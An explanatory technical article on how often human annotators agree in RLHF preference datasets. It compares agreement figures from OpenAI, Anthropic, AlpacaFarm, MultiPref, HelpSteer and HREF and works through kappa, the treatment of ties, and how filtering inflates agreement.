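# Human agreement rates in preference datasets and the label noise they imply

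## What is a preference label, and how is agreement measured?

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt an annotator picked as the better one. The prompt and its two responses together are called a preference pair. Companies that build chat assistants use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that comes after the model has learned to predict text from large collections of documents. In RLHF, developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind of response that people choose.

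Most of these prompts have no answer key, so researchers compare labels with each other. They show two people the same pair of responses, such as two short poems, and count how often both choose the same one. The two people typically agree on 60 to 75 percent of pairs. How to interpret this rate depends on whose choices the researchers compared, how often guesses would have matched, and what they did with ties.

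### From a comparison to a score

Projects collect preference labels in different ways. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. Workers on the red-teaming task tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful response, so the response they chose is the worse one. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

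For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, each labeler ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Those 36 pairs are far from independent because they all come from one person's ordering. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into one dataset as if they were separate, the model they trained on them overfitted within a single pass through the data. An agreement rate computed from such pairs is likewise based on fewer separate judgments than the number of pairs suggests.

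Some interfaces also have annotators rate how much better the preferred response is. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale whose middle value means "about the same" with the eight-point scale of Anthropic's early work, which has no middle value, so annotators must favor one response. For training, almost everyone then reduces the ratings to one chosen and one rejected response.

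The model that learns from these pairs is the reward model: a network, usually a language model with a new output layer, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers fit it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives responses *a* and *b* the scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the probability that an annotator prefers *a* is

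$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

This is a logistic function of the score difference. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

Training makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. When the gap between the two scores is 2, the loss is 0.13 for a label that favors the higher-scored response and 2.13 for a label that favors the other, so labels of the second kind push training toward a smaller gap. If annotators split 90 to 10 on some kind of pair, the total loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2. The best gap is 0.85 for a 70 to 30 split and zero for an even split.

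Under this formula, labels are therefore nearly random when two responses are close in quality and consistent when one is much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, divide the quality gap by a noise scale β, so a larger β makes labels less sensitive to quality. Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. When they drew 300,000 labels from the formula without rescaling the gap, 33.6 percent favored the response with the lower score.

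*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the effect of contrary labels by randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on 0 to 50 percent of Anthropic's published pairs. For a small model (DeBERTa), the average score gap between the two responses halved when 16 percent of pairs were swapped, and for a larger one (Gemma-2-2B) it halved at 33 percent. Both percentages exclude any noise already in the crowdworkers' labels.

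Label noise also seems to worsen overoptimization, the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Overoptimization can happen without noise, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model as the judge and always labeled the response it scored higher as preferred, and quality still rose and then declined. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found the same rise and fall with human labels and with simulated labels that included random flips, but no fall with the more consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. The paper suggests that the variability of human labels may explain part of the effect, but the comparison is too coarse to settle this.

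### Agreement with whom

Researchers use the word "agreement" for several quantities. The simplest is pairwise agreement (*A*): the share of response pairs on which two annotators from the same pool choose the same response. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6 percent among the labelers who produced their training data. Pairwise agreement can be computed only for pairs that more than one person judged, so *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) discards every summary comparison with a single annotator before computing it. The rate measured on these pairs applies to the rest of a dataset only if the remaining pairs are similar.

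Agreement with the majority compares one annotator with the vote of several others, and it is higher than agreement between two annotators. If 80 percent of a pool would prefer response *a* on a certain pair, two annotators drawn at random both pick *a* with probability 0.64 and both pick *b* with probability 0.04, so *A* is 68 percent. One annotator matches the majority of three others 74 percent of the time, or 84 percent if the annotator's own vote is one of the three. Dubois and colleagues compare each annotator with a majority of three others (66 percent), and they also report the complement, an error of 0.35, under the name "variance".

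Agreement with the researchers measures how closely an annotator follows the researchers' reading of the task. Two crowdworkers can agree with each other perfectly and both disagree with the researchers. This measure is mostly used to screen annotators. Dubois and colleagues started with 34 candidates and kept the 16 who matched the researchers' labels more than 70 percent of the time. Any agreement rate later measured in that pool describes annotators selected for agreeing with the researchers.

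Agreement between a reward model and human labels is usually called accuracy, which is the share of labels for which the model scores the chosen response higher. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.4 percent, and 69.6 percent on labelers whose choices the model had never seen. A trained model returns the same scores every time, so only the human labels vary from one draw to the next. On the 80-to-20 pair above, a model that always scored *a* higher would match 80 percent of individual labels, while two people would match each other 68 percent of the time.

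### Correcting for chance

If two annotators each choose between two responses by flipping a coin, they will agree half the time on average, because both pick the first response a quarter of the time and both pick the second a quarter of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 50 percent, so a raw agreement rate of 73 percent is 23 points above chance out of a possible 50.

Cohen's kappa turns that into a formula. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

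$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Suppose two annotators label the same 200 pairs, and each chooses the first response 100 times. They both choose the first response on 73 pairs, both choose the second on 73, and disagree on the other 54. Observed agreement is 146 out of 200, or 73 percent. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46. This value is commonly called "moderate", though James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that the thresholds behind such labels are not universally accepted.

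Other coefficients also correct for chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators per item. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle missing labels. Gwet's AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, meant to stay stable when one label dominates. On the 200 balanced pairs, alpha (0.461) and AC1 (0.46) are nearly identical.

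The coefficients diverge when labels are skewed. Suppose two annotators compare a strong model with a weak one on 100 prompts. Each prefers the strong model's response on 85 of them, and they agree on 80 (75 for the strong model, 5 for the weak one). Chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so kappa is 0.055 / 0.255, or 0.22, even though raw agreement is 80 percent. AC1 on the same choices is 0.73. If the screen shuffles the sides and the same choices are recorded as "left" or "right", each annotator picks "left" about half the time, chance agreement drops to 0.5, and kappa rises to 0.60. When the interface shuffles sides and the researchers code by side, kappa on a two-way choice is about 2*A* − 1, where *A* is the raw agreement rate, so it adds no information to that rate.

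A real example of high agreement with low kappa has to come from outside preference pairs. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark Danish test questions as culturally sensitive or not. All three agreed on 84 percent of the questions, which gives 89 percent pairwise agreement. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25, while AC1 was 0.88, because nearly every rating was "sensitive".

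No coefficient in this family corrects for a bias that the annotators share. If two people ignore the content and always choose the longer response, they agree on every pair and score a kappa of 1. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* did lean toward longer outputs. James makes the general point that agreement shows annotators are consistent, but not that they measured the right thing.

### Graded scales and ties

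On a graded scale, the exact-match rate understates how much two people agree. In the invented example below, two annotators score ten pairs on the five-point scale, where 1 means *a* is much better, 3 means a tie, and 5 means *b* is much better.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator X | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
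| Annotator Y | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

They give identical scores on three pairs. Chance would produce 2.4 matches on average, so the ordinary kappa is only 0.08. But nearly all the mismatches are one step wide, and weighted kappa counts these as partial agreement. It gives each pair a penalty that grows with the distance between the two scores, divides the average penalty by the average expected from random matching of the same scores, and subtracts the result from 1. When the penalty equals the distance (linear weights), the averages are 0.8 and 1.24, and kappa is 0.35. When it equals the squared distance (quadratic weights), they are 1.0 and 2.46, and kappa is 0.59.

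A quadratic-weighted kappa cannot be compared directly with a kappa from a two-way choice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset in which annotators scored each response separately and the preference is the difference between the scores. A difference of 1 counts as a slight preference, and a difference of 2 or more counts as a significant one.

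Ties further widen the range of possible agreement rates. With the verdicts on the ten pairs reduced to *a*, *b* or tie, neither annotator called a tie on six pairs, and they agree on five of those. Both called a tie on pair 7, and exactly one did on each of pairs 8, 9 and 10.

| Treatment of ties | Pairs counted | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair with a tie | 6 | 5 | 83% |
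| Count every tie as disagreement | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Treat "tie" as a third category | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Forbid ties; undecided annotators flip a coin | 10 | 7 on average | 70% |

Dropping the ties also raises the chance baseline on these pairs, from 33 percent with three categories to 50 percent. Kappa rises from 0.40, at 60 percent agreement, to 0.67.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports how often a trained in-house group and a group of outside annotators agreed on 209 pairs. Each group judged the first response in a pair as "good", "same" or "bad", meaning better than, equal to or worse than the second. Their verdicts matched on 70 percent of pairs and were opposite on only 4.5 percent. On the other 25.5 percent, one group chose "same" and the other did not. Excluding every pair that either group labeled "same" would have raised the agreement rate to 94 percent if none of the matches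 were shared ties, and to 87 percent if shared ties made up 40 of the 70 percentage points.

The right way to treat ties depends on the purpose. A developer who trains only on clear preferences can justify dropping ties, provided the report gives the share of pairs dropped. But agreement calculated without ties makes forced two-way labels look far less noisy than they are, because it leaves out the pairs on which a forced label would be closest to random.

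## What agreement did the first preference datasets report?

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tuned the language model GPT-2 on human choices and then checked how often the labelers agreed (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Labelers chose the most positive continuation of a book passage in one task and the best summary of a Reddit post in another. Each query showed four candidate texts, so that a labeler could judge several after reading the passage once. Labelers had to pick a single best text, so two people who guessed would agree 25 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a choice between two texts.

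Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the freelance labelers. It taught the task to a few trusted people, had them answer many queries, and kept the queries on which several of them agreed as test questions. Scale then mixed the test questions in with the freelancers' real ones and dropped the freelancers who did badly. These test questions have fairly clear answers, so passing them is weak evidence of how consistent a freelancer is on close calls.

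For 5 percent of the queries, five different labelers each gave an answer. After collecting the data, Ziegler and colleagues took 100 of these queries, all with texts from the untuned model, and two authors labeled each one.

| Who agreed (choice among four) | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
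| Two people guessing | 25% | 25% |

The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on what the 38 and 46 percent figures measure. The main text gives them as the rates at which authors agreed with Scale's labelers, while the appendix gives them as the rates at which the labelers agreed with each other. The appendix is probably right. Five labelers but only two authors judged each query, so estimates that involve an author should be less certain, and in the appendix all of those estimates have the wider error bars.

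### Careless labelers or different standards?

The three rates together help to show whether the labelers were noisier versions of the authors or were judging something else. Suppose a labeler judges as an author would on a share *w* of the queries and guesses on the rest. If two authors agree at rate $A_a$, then

$$A_{\text{labelers}} = 0.25 + w^2 (A_a - 0.25), \qquad A_{\text{author, labeler}} = 0.25 + w (A_a - 0.25)$$

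On sentiment, labelers agreed with each other 38 percent of the time, which gives *w* = 0.59 and predicts that an author and a labeler agree 47 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues measured 44 percent, so careless labelers would explain the data well enough. On summaries, labelers agreed with each other 46 percent of the time, which gives *w* = 0.76 and predicts 52 percent agreement between an author and a labeler. The measured rate was 38 percent, almost three error bars lower. The labelers seem to have agreed with each other about some feature of the summaries that the authors did not value.

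Labelers may have favored copied text. The tuned summarizer copied whole sentences from the Reddit post 71 percent of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96 percent of posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

### What a four-way rate means on pairs

The authors' 61 percent agreement rate is for choices among four responses, so it isn't directly comparable to the 60 to 75 percent typical for pairs. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model with the four-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance of choosing a response is proportional to *e* raised to its score. Under that formula, the same four-way rate can correspond to different pairwise rates, depending on how the four responses differ. The table below shows two cases, assuming that every query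 is alike. In the first, one response stands out and the other three are equally good; in the second, the four scores are evenly spaced. The pairwise rate is the average over the six possible pairs.

| Four-way agreement | Pairwise rate, one response stands out | Pairwise rate, evenly spaced scores |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (labelers, sentiment) | 59% | 64% |
| 46% (labelers, summaries) | 62% | 70% |
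| 61% (authors, summaries) | 67% | 80% |

So the authors were probably about as consistent as careful labelers in later projects, and Scale's labelers were probably somewhat less consistent. The range is too wide for a more precise comparison.

### Labelers trained to match the researchers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to close the gap between labelers and researchers. They sent out comparisons in large batches, whereas the 2019 project had collected many of its labels during training. They also gave labelers detailed instructions and kept in close touch with them through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements.

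Labelers compared two summaries of a Reddit post. Before reading the post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed after reading it. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

Stiennon and colleagues recruited labelers through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. In a paid training round, labelers learned immediately after some comparisons which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only people who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with them, and later fired the weakest performers. Most of the 64,832 published comparisons have a single label, but 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compute agreement throughout the project. To detect drifting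 standards, most batches also repeated one kind of comparison, between a baseline model's summary and a human-written one. The share of labelers who preferred each stayed roughly constant.

The paper's best-known figures are 77 ± 2 percent agreement between labelers and researchers and 73 ± 4 percent between researchers, with error bars of one standard error. Both rates cover only pairs in which the same small model, tuned on human-written summaries, wrote both candidates, because the researchers had labeled more of these pairs than of any other kind. If the judgments were independent, the error bars imply roughly 440 labeler–researcher comparisons and 120 between researchers. Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent and ignored the confidence ratings. As the invented example with ties showed, dropping undecided pairs can raise a rate by more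 than ten points.

The 4-point gap between labeler–researcher agreement (77 percent) and researcher–researcher agreement (73 percent) is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points, so it isn't good evidence that the labelers matched the researchers better than the researchers matched each other. The paper's introduction describes labeler–researcher agreement as slightly lower. If both figures were exact, the labelers would also have to agree with each other at least 82 percent of the time, which would be odd. As chance-corrected scores, 73 percent is 0.46 and 77 percent is 0.54. When people judge independently, the squared score between two groups cannot exceed the product of the scores within each group (an instance of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the labelers would need a score of at least 0.54² / 0.46 = 0.63 among themselves, which is 82 percent agreement.

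In the corpus that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their reward model, labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time and with researchers 73 ± 3 percent of the time. In the comparisons behind the paper's main results, the rates were 73 ± 2 percent between labelers and 73 ± 3 percent between labelers and researchers. A labeler was thus about as likely to agree with a researcher as with another labeler. By this measure the labelers' training worked, since they appear to have adopted the researchers' standard. Scale's labelers had not done so for summaries in 2019. The 72 percent is also the agreement rate among people whom the team had selected and coached toward one reading of the task.

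On news articles, labelers in the same paper agreed with each other 66.9 percent of the time. They rated single summaries from 1 to 7, so the preferences probably come from comparing two ratings. In another check, some labelers made small edits to improve a summary, and others compared it with the original without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited version about 85 percent of the time (the main text gives 84.1 and the appendix 85.6). This rate measures agreement between an editor's intention and a reader's choice, on pairs where the editor had a specific reason to think one version was better. Across the paper, rates range from about 65 to 85 percent, depending on the difficulty of the pair.

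Stiennon and colleagues also tried to clean the training labels, but it did not help. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still better to keep than to discard, and excluding the workers who agreed least with the researchers brought no gain. They trained on nearly all the labels, so the 72 percent figure applies to the data as they used it. They did filter the validation set they used to choose between reward models, keeping only labels confident enough that they expected them to match a researcher's about 80 percent of the time.

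### Rankings of open-ended responses

OpenAI's InstructGPT project moved from summaries to a much wider range of requests, most of them from customers of its models. The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and screened them more elaborately than before. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, and wrote their own answers to delicate prompts. The team compared the flags and rankings with its own, using 75 percent agreement as a soft cutoff. Those who passed became the training labelers, whose choices trained the reward model.

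Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time. Held-out labelers, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time. These rates correspond to roughly 900 and 1,000 independent pairs if the error bars are standard errors, or about 3,400 and 4,000 if they are 95 percent intervals. The number of separate judgments was probably smaller, because each ranking produced several pairs.

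The unscreened group agreed 4.7 points more often, a difference more than twice its combined error. Screening for agreement with researchers should have the opposite effect. The rates probably differ because the two groups judged different material. The training comparisons came mostly from models tuned on example answers, which produce responses of similar quality. The held-out labelers judged finished models ranging from the original GPT-3 to much better successors, and wide gaps in quality make it easier to agree. In one such evaluation, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 on 85 percent of prompts. The instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first for the training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Nobody can tell how much each of these changes contributed without rates for both groups on the same pairs.

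The interface also encouraged labelers to rank two responses equally when they seemed similar in quality, but the team gave no rule for counting ties where it reported the two rates. If it dropped tied pairs, 72.6 percent overstates how consistently labelers would agree if they had to pick one response.

InstructGPT calls its agreement rates "quite high" and compares them with the 73 ± 4 percent from the summarization project. That figure is for agreement between researchers, and the summarization project's rate for two labelers is 72 percent. The rates are still close, since InstructGPT's is 72.6 percent. This is somewhat surprising because the InstructGPT labelers were judging stories, advice and code questions instead of short summaries.

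### Screening for good writing

For its helpful-and-harmless data, Anthropic checked samples of workers' writing instead of screening workers on agreement. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's crowdwork marketplace, Mechanical Turk, and later added workers from Upwork. About 20 of the Mechanical Turk workers produced some 80 percent of the data in the early phase. The researchers hoped that a varied dataset and the combined judgment of many people would be worth as much as a smaller set of carefully checked labels.

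The researchers measured agreement only afterwards and found "poor average agreement (about 63%)" between themselves and the crowdworkers. The rate comes from about 320 comparisons in the test set, so its standard error is 2.7 points. The researchers suspected that these comparisons were unrepresentative, because their reward model scored several points lower on them than on the whole test set. The true rate could therefore be a little higher.

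Ties cannot explain the low figure, because the dataset contains none. It also excludes comparisons where the crowdworker chose the weakest preference the interface offered, and removing such near-ties normally raises agreement.

The 63 percent is the rate of agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, so it doesn't show how often two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Anthropic let the workers define "helpful" and "harmful" largely for themselves, and they may have settled on standards that the researchers did not share, much as the summary labelers did in 2019. The reward model, which was trained on the crowdworkers' labels, matched the crowdworkers' choices more often than the researchers did, which is some evidence for this explanation. Deriving a label error from the 63 percent as if it were the agreement between two annotators requires an assumption that the Anthropic team never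 tested.

For *AlpacaFarm* in 2023, Dubois and colleagues went back to screening on agreement, keeping 16 of 34 candidates. Their 66 percent, the rate at which one annotator matched the majority of three others, can be turned into a range for pairwise agreement. If a share *p* of the pool prefers one of the two responses, let $u = (2p-1)^2$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous one. Then

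$$\text{two annotators agree: } \frac{1+u}{2}, \qquad \text{one matches the majority of three others: } \frac{1}{2} + \frac{u(3-u)}{4}$$

If every pair had the same split, a majority rate of 66 percent would mean *u* = 0.23 and a pairwise agreement of 62 percent. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest evenly split, both rates would be 66 percent. Every other mixture of pairs gives a pairwise agreement between these two values. Pairwise agreement in *AlpacaFarm* was therefore about 62 to 66 percent, well below the OpenAI figures despite the screening.

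### Which of these rates can be compared

The table sorts the rates by who agreed with whom. All but the last three rows refer to a choice between two responses.

| Who was compared | Collection | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | Stiennon and colleagues, training corpus | 72% |
| Two labelers | Stiennon and colleagues, main evaluations | 73 ± 2% |
| Two labelers | Stiennon and colleagues, news articles | 66.9% |
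| Two labelers | InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| Two labelers | InstructGPT, held-out labelers | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Labeler and researcher | Stiennon and colleagues, pairs from one small model | 77 ± 2% |
| Labeler and researcher | Stiennon and colleagues, training corpus | 73 ± 3% |
| Labeler and researcher | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | about 63% |
| Two researchers | Stiennon and colleagues, pairs from one small model | 73 ± 4% |
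| One annotator and the majority of three others | *AlpacaFarm* | 66% (62–66% pairwise) |
| Two labelers, four options | Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment and summaries | 38 ± 2% and 46 ± 2% |
| Author and labeler, four options | Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment and summaries | 44 ± 5% and 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors, four options | Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment and summaries | 62 ± 5% and 61 ± 5% |

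The agreement rates between two labelers are the most useful. The 72 percent for Reddit summaries and the 72.6 percent for InstructGPT's training labelers both describe data that was used to train a reward model, and both come from labelers whom OpenAI had screened against its own researchers. These two rates are comparable, with the reservation about ties, and so is the converted range for *AlpacaFarm*. InstructGPT's 77.3 percent is also comparable in principle, but it probably reflects easier pairs, so it is a poor guide to the noise in training labels. The news rate is based on ratings of single summaries, and I would not attribute its difference from 72 percent to the subject matter alone.

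Anthropic's 63 percent agreement should be compared with the 73 ± 3 percent between labelers and researchers in the summarization corpus, not with the 77 percent measured on pairs from one small model. The 10-point gap is real, at about two and a half times its combined standard error. But the two projects differed in the task and in how they screened and coached labelers, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

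The four-way rates can be compared directly only with one another. Under the conversion above, the authors' 61 percent agreement on summaries corresponds to between 67 and 80 percent on pairs. Researchers reached 73 percent a year later on the same kind of Reddit post, which is within that range.

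## What agreement do collections since 2024 report?

Most pairs in the older datasets have a single label, and the published agreement rates come from a smaller sample that more than one person labeled. Since 2024, several teams have paid for three to five labels on every pair, which lets them measure agreement across a whole dataset. Most of them report weighted kappas, matches with a majority vote, or figures computed after removing the labels that disagreed most, rather than a plain pairwise rate. These figures have to be converted before they can be compared with the 72 percent from the summarization project, and some cannot be converted.

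### MultiPref

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened domain experts judged each pair on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. *Diverging Preferences* gives a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268 for the dataset.

A quadratic-weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation between two annotators' scores, so it can be turned into a rough pairwise rate. Suppose that every preference is equally strong, so that annotators in effect choose between two values. Or suppose that preferences spread in a bell curve around indifference, with many near-ties and few strong verdicts. The chance that two annotators favor the same response is then

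$$A_{\text{equal strength}} = \frac{1+\kappa}{2}, \qquad A_{\text{bell curve}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \kappa}{\pi}$$

For a kappa of 0.268, these give 63 and 59 percent. The range is a rough guide, not a strict bound, and assumes that undecided annotators have to pick a side.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that, in the same labels, the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time, which contradicts the assumption behind MultiPref that annotators within one group do not vary. Jha appears to count "tie" as a third verdict, so an expert who calls a tie disagrees with one who slightly prefers the first response. The figure therefore does not mean that experts agree no more often than coin flips. In the invented ten-pair example, counting ties this way gave 60 percent agreement, while a forced choice gave 70.

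The crowdworkers were probably no more consistent. On 27.6 percent of the pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts agreed on 49.9 percent of all pairs, so the crowdworkers agreed on about 55 percent of the pairs where the experts did (27.6 divided by 49.9). Unless the crowdworkers agreed more often on the pairs that split the experts, their overall rate is at most about 55 percent, again counting ties as a separate verdict.

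*Diverging Preferences* also counts the pairs on which annotators preferred opposite responses, leaving out those where nobody felt strongly. Such pairs make up 39 percent of MultiPref. This share is not directly comparable with the agreement rates of the older projects, because a larger panel has more chances to contain a dissenter. If four people judge a pair and *u* is again the squared margin by which the pool prefers one response, all four agree with probability (1 + 6*u* + *u*²)/8. At the 72 percent pairwise agreement of the summarization project, a panel of four would have at least one dissenter on 49 to 52 percent of pairs, and a panel of three on 42 percent. The share of contested pairs therefore depends on the number of annotators and is not an error rate.

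### Why HelpSteer2 has kappas from 0.39 to 0.88

HelpSteer2 shows how much a published agreement figure depends on what the team did before computing it. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI. At least three of them rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. When the three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. The same annotators also compared the two responses to each prompt directly, and Nvidia published those preferences a few months later in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025). They chose among six options, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and could also reject both responses as invalid.

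| HelpSteer2 labels | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Preferences derived from ratings, all annotations kept | 0.389 |
| Helpfulness ratings, first collection | 0.465 |
| Helpfulness ratings, after changes to guidelines and removal of labels | 0.706 |
| Helpfulness ratings, after removal of contested pairs | 0.791 |
| Direct preferences, raw | 0.489 |
| Direct preferences, three closest labels, contested pairs removed | 0.843 |
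| Direct preferences, pairs that average to zero also removed | 0.878 |

The low figures describe the labels as annotators gave them. The conversion above gives pairwise agreement of 63 to 69 percent for the derived preferences and 66 to 74 percent for the raw direct preferences. People seem to agree somewhat more when they compare two responses directly than when researchers subtract one rating from the other. Subtraction turns two equal ratings into a tie, but annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs whose responses received the same helpfulness score.

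The high figures come after filtering. For the ratings, part of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 may be a real improvement, because Nvidia and its vendor clarified the guidelines on edge cases during the collection. But they also kept only the three ratings that agreed best out of as many as five, and the vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with others. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues do not separate the effect of better instructions from the effect of filtering.

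For the direct preferences, the team keeps the three closest scores for each pair and drops the pair if those scores span more than 2 points. If four annotators score a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, the three closest scores are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is dropped. The team also leaves a pair out of training if the average of its three scores rounds to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1. About 70 percent of the pairs pass both filters.

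These cuts would produce a high kappa even from meaningless labels. If three annotators pick among the six options at random, 60 of the 216 possible combinations have a spread of 2 or less. Among those 60, the average squared difference between two annotators is 1.47, while randomly matching the same scores would give 8.6. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.47/8.6, or 0.83. Removing the six combinations whose average rounds to zero raises it to 0.86. Nvidia's filtered figures are 0.843 and 0.878. (If the penalty treats −1 and 1 as neighboring steps, the random-label values are 0.76 and 0.77.)

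Nvidia's annotators clearly agreed more often than chance would predict. The filtering rule would discard 72 percent of randomly scored pairs, but it discarded only 10 percent of theirs, although some of those pairs had spare labels to choose from. The raw kappa of 0.489 also shows real agreement. The filtered kappa adds almost nothing to that evidence, because the filter guarantees a high value. Measuring how reliable the surviving labels are would require new annotators, who had no part in the filtering, to label those pairs.

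Filtering can still improve training data. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, Wang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter reward model reached 88.8 percent after training on HelpSteer2. The same base model reached 66.1 percent when trained on the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per response. The responses and the collection procedure had also changed, so the gain cannot be attributed to filtering alone.

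### HelpSteer3

Nvidia's next collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is among the largest with several labels per pair. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judged its 40,476 pairs, with three to five people rating each pair on the same six-option scale. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science subset, work experience in software engineering for the code subset, and fluency in the language for the multilingual subset.

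HelpSteer3 reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 overall, with 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for the multilingual subset. Wang and colleagues attribute this agreement to strict recruitment and quality control, and to removing outliers and contested pairs. That filtering gives even random labels a kappa of about 0.8, so these figures are poor evidence that specialists agree more than generalists do.

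Annotators in the multilingual subset appear to have disagreed about as much as those who rated general prompts, despite the lower kappa. A different vendor, Translated, ran the multilingual subset, and its annotators gave mostly mild preferences, while Scale AI's annotators more often said that a response was clearly better. Kappa divides the disagreement by the spread of the scores, so the same disagreement yields a lower kappa when scores cluster near zero. The standard deviations of the final preferences are 2.04 for general prompts and 1.70 for multilingual ones. Combined with the kappas, these imply an average squared difference between two annotators of about 0.9 in both subsets.

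The paper also compares HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference. The 9,125 older pairs in that comparison include those with an average preference of zero, but the older paper reports 0.878 only without those pairs and 0.843 with them. HelpSteer3's analysis includes its zero-average pairs, so the apparent gain of 0.012 may come from comparing a figure that includes such pairs with one that excludes them.

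### Human agreement in tests of automatic judges

Researchers who use a language model to judge responses need human verdicts to check it against, and they often publish the human agreement rate for comparison. These sets of verdicts are small, but the researchers usually describe how they measured agreement more precisely than the builders of training data do.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four labels on each of 1,752 pairs for *HREF*. The prompts cover 11 kinds of task, from brainstorming to reasoning over tables of numbers. Every pair compares a response from one of 32 models with a response from the same strong baseline model. The 16 annotators held at least a bachelor's degree and had correctly judged at least 9 of 10 test pairs with a clear winner. They could call a tie but did so only 4.9 percent of the time.

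The published human rate is 67.0 percent. Like *AlpacaFarm*'s 66 percent, it is how often one annotator agrees with the majority of three others, so the same conversion applies and gives a pairwise agreement of 62 to 67 percent. The conversion ignores ties, but this should matter little here because random choice scored 48.2 percent on the same measure, close to the 50 percent expected without ties.

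| Kind of task in HREF | One annotator and the majority of three others | Pairwise equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 59.5% | 57–60% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% | 59–63% |
| Summarization | 63.4% | 59–63% |
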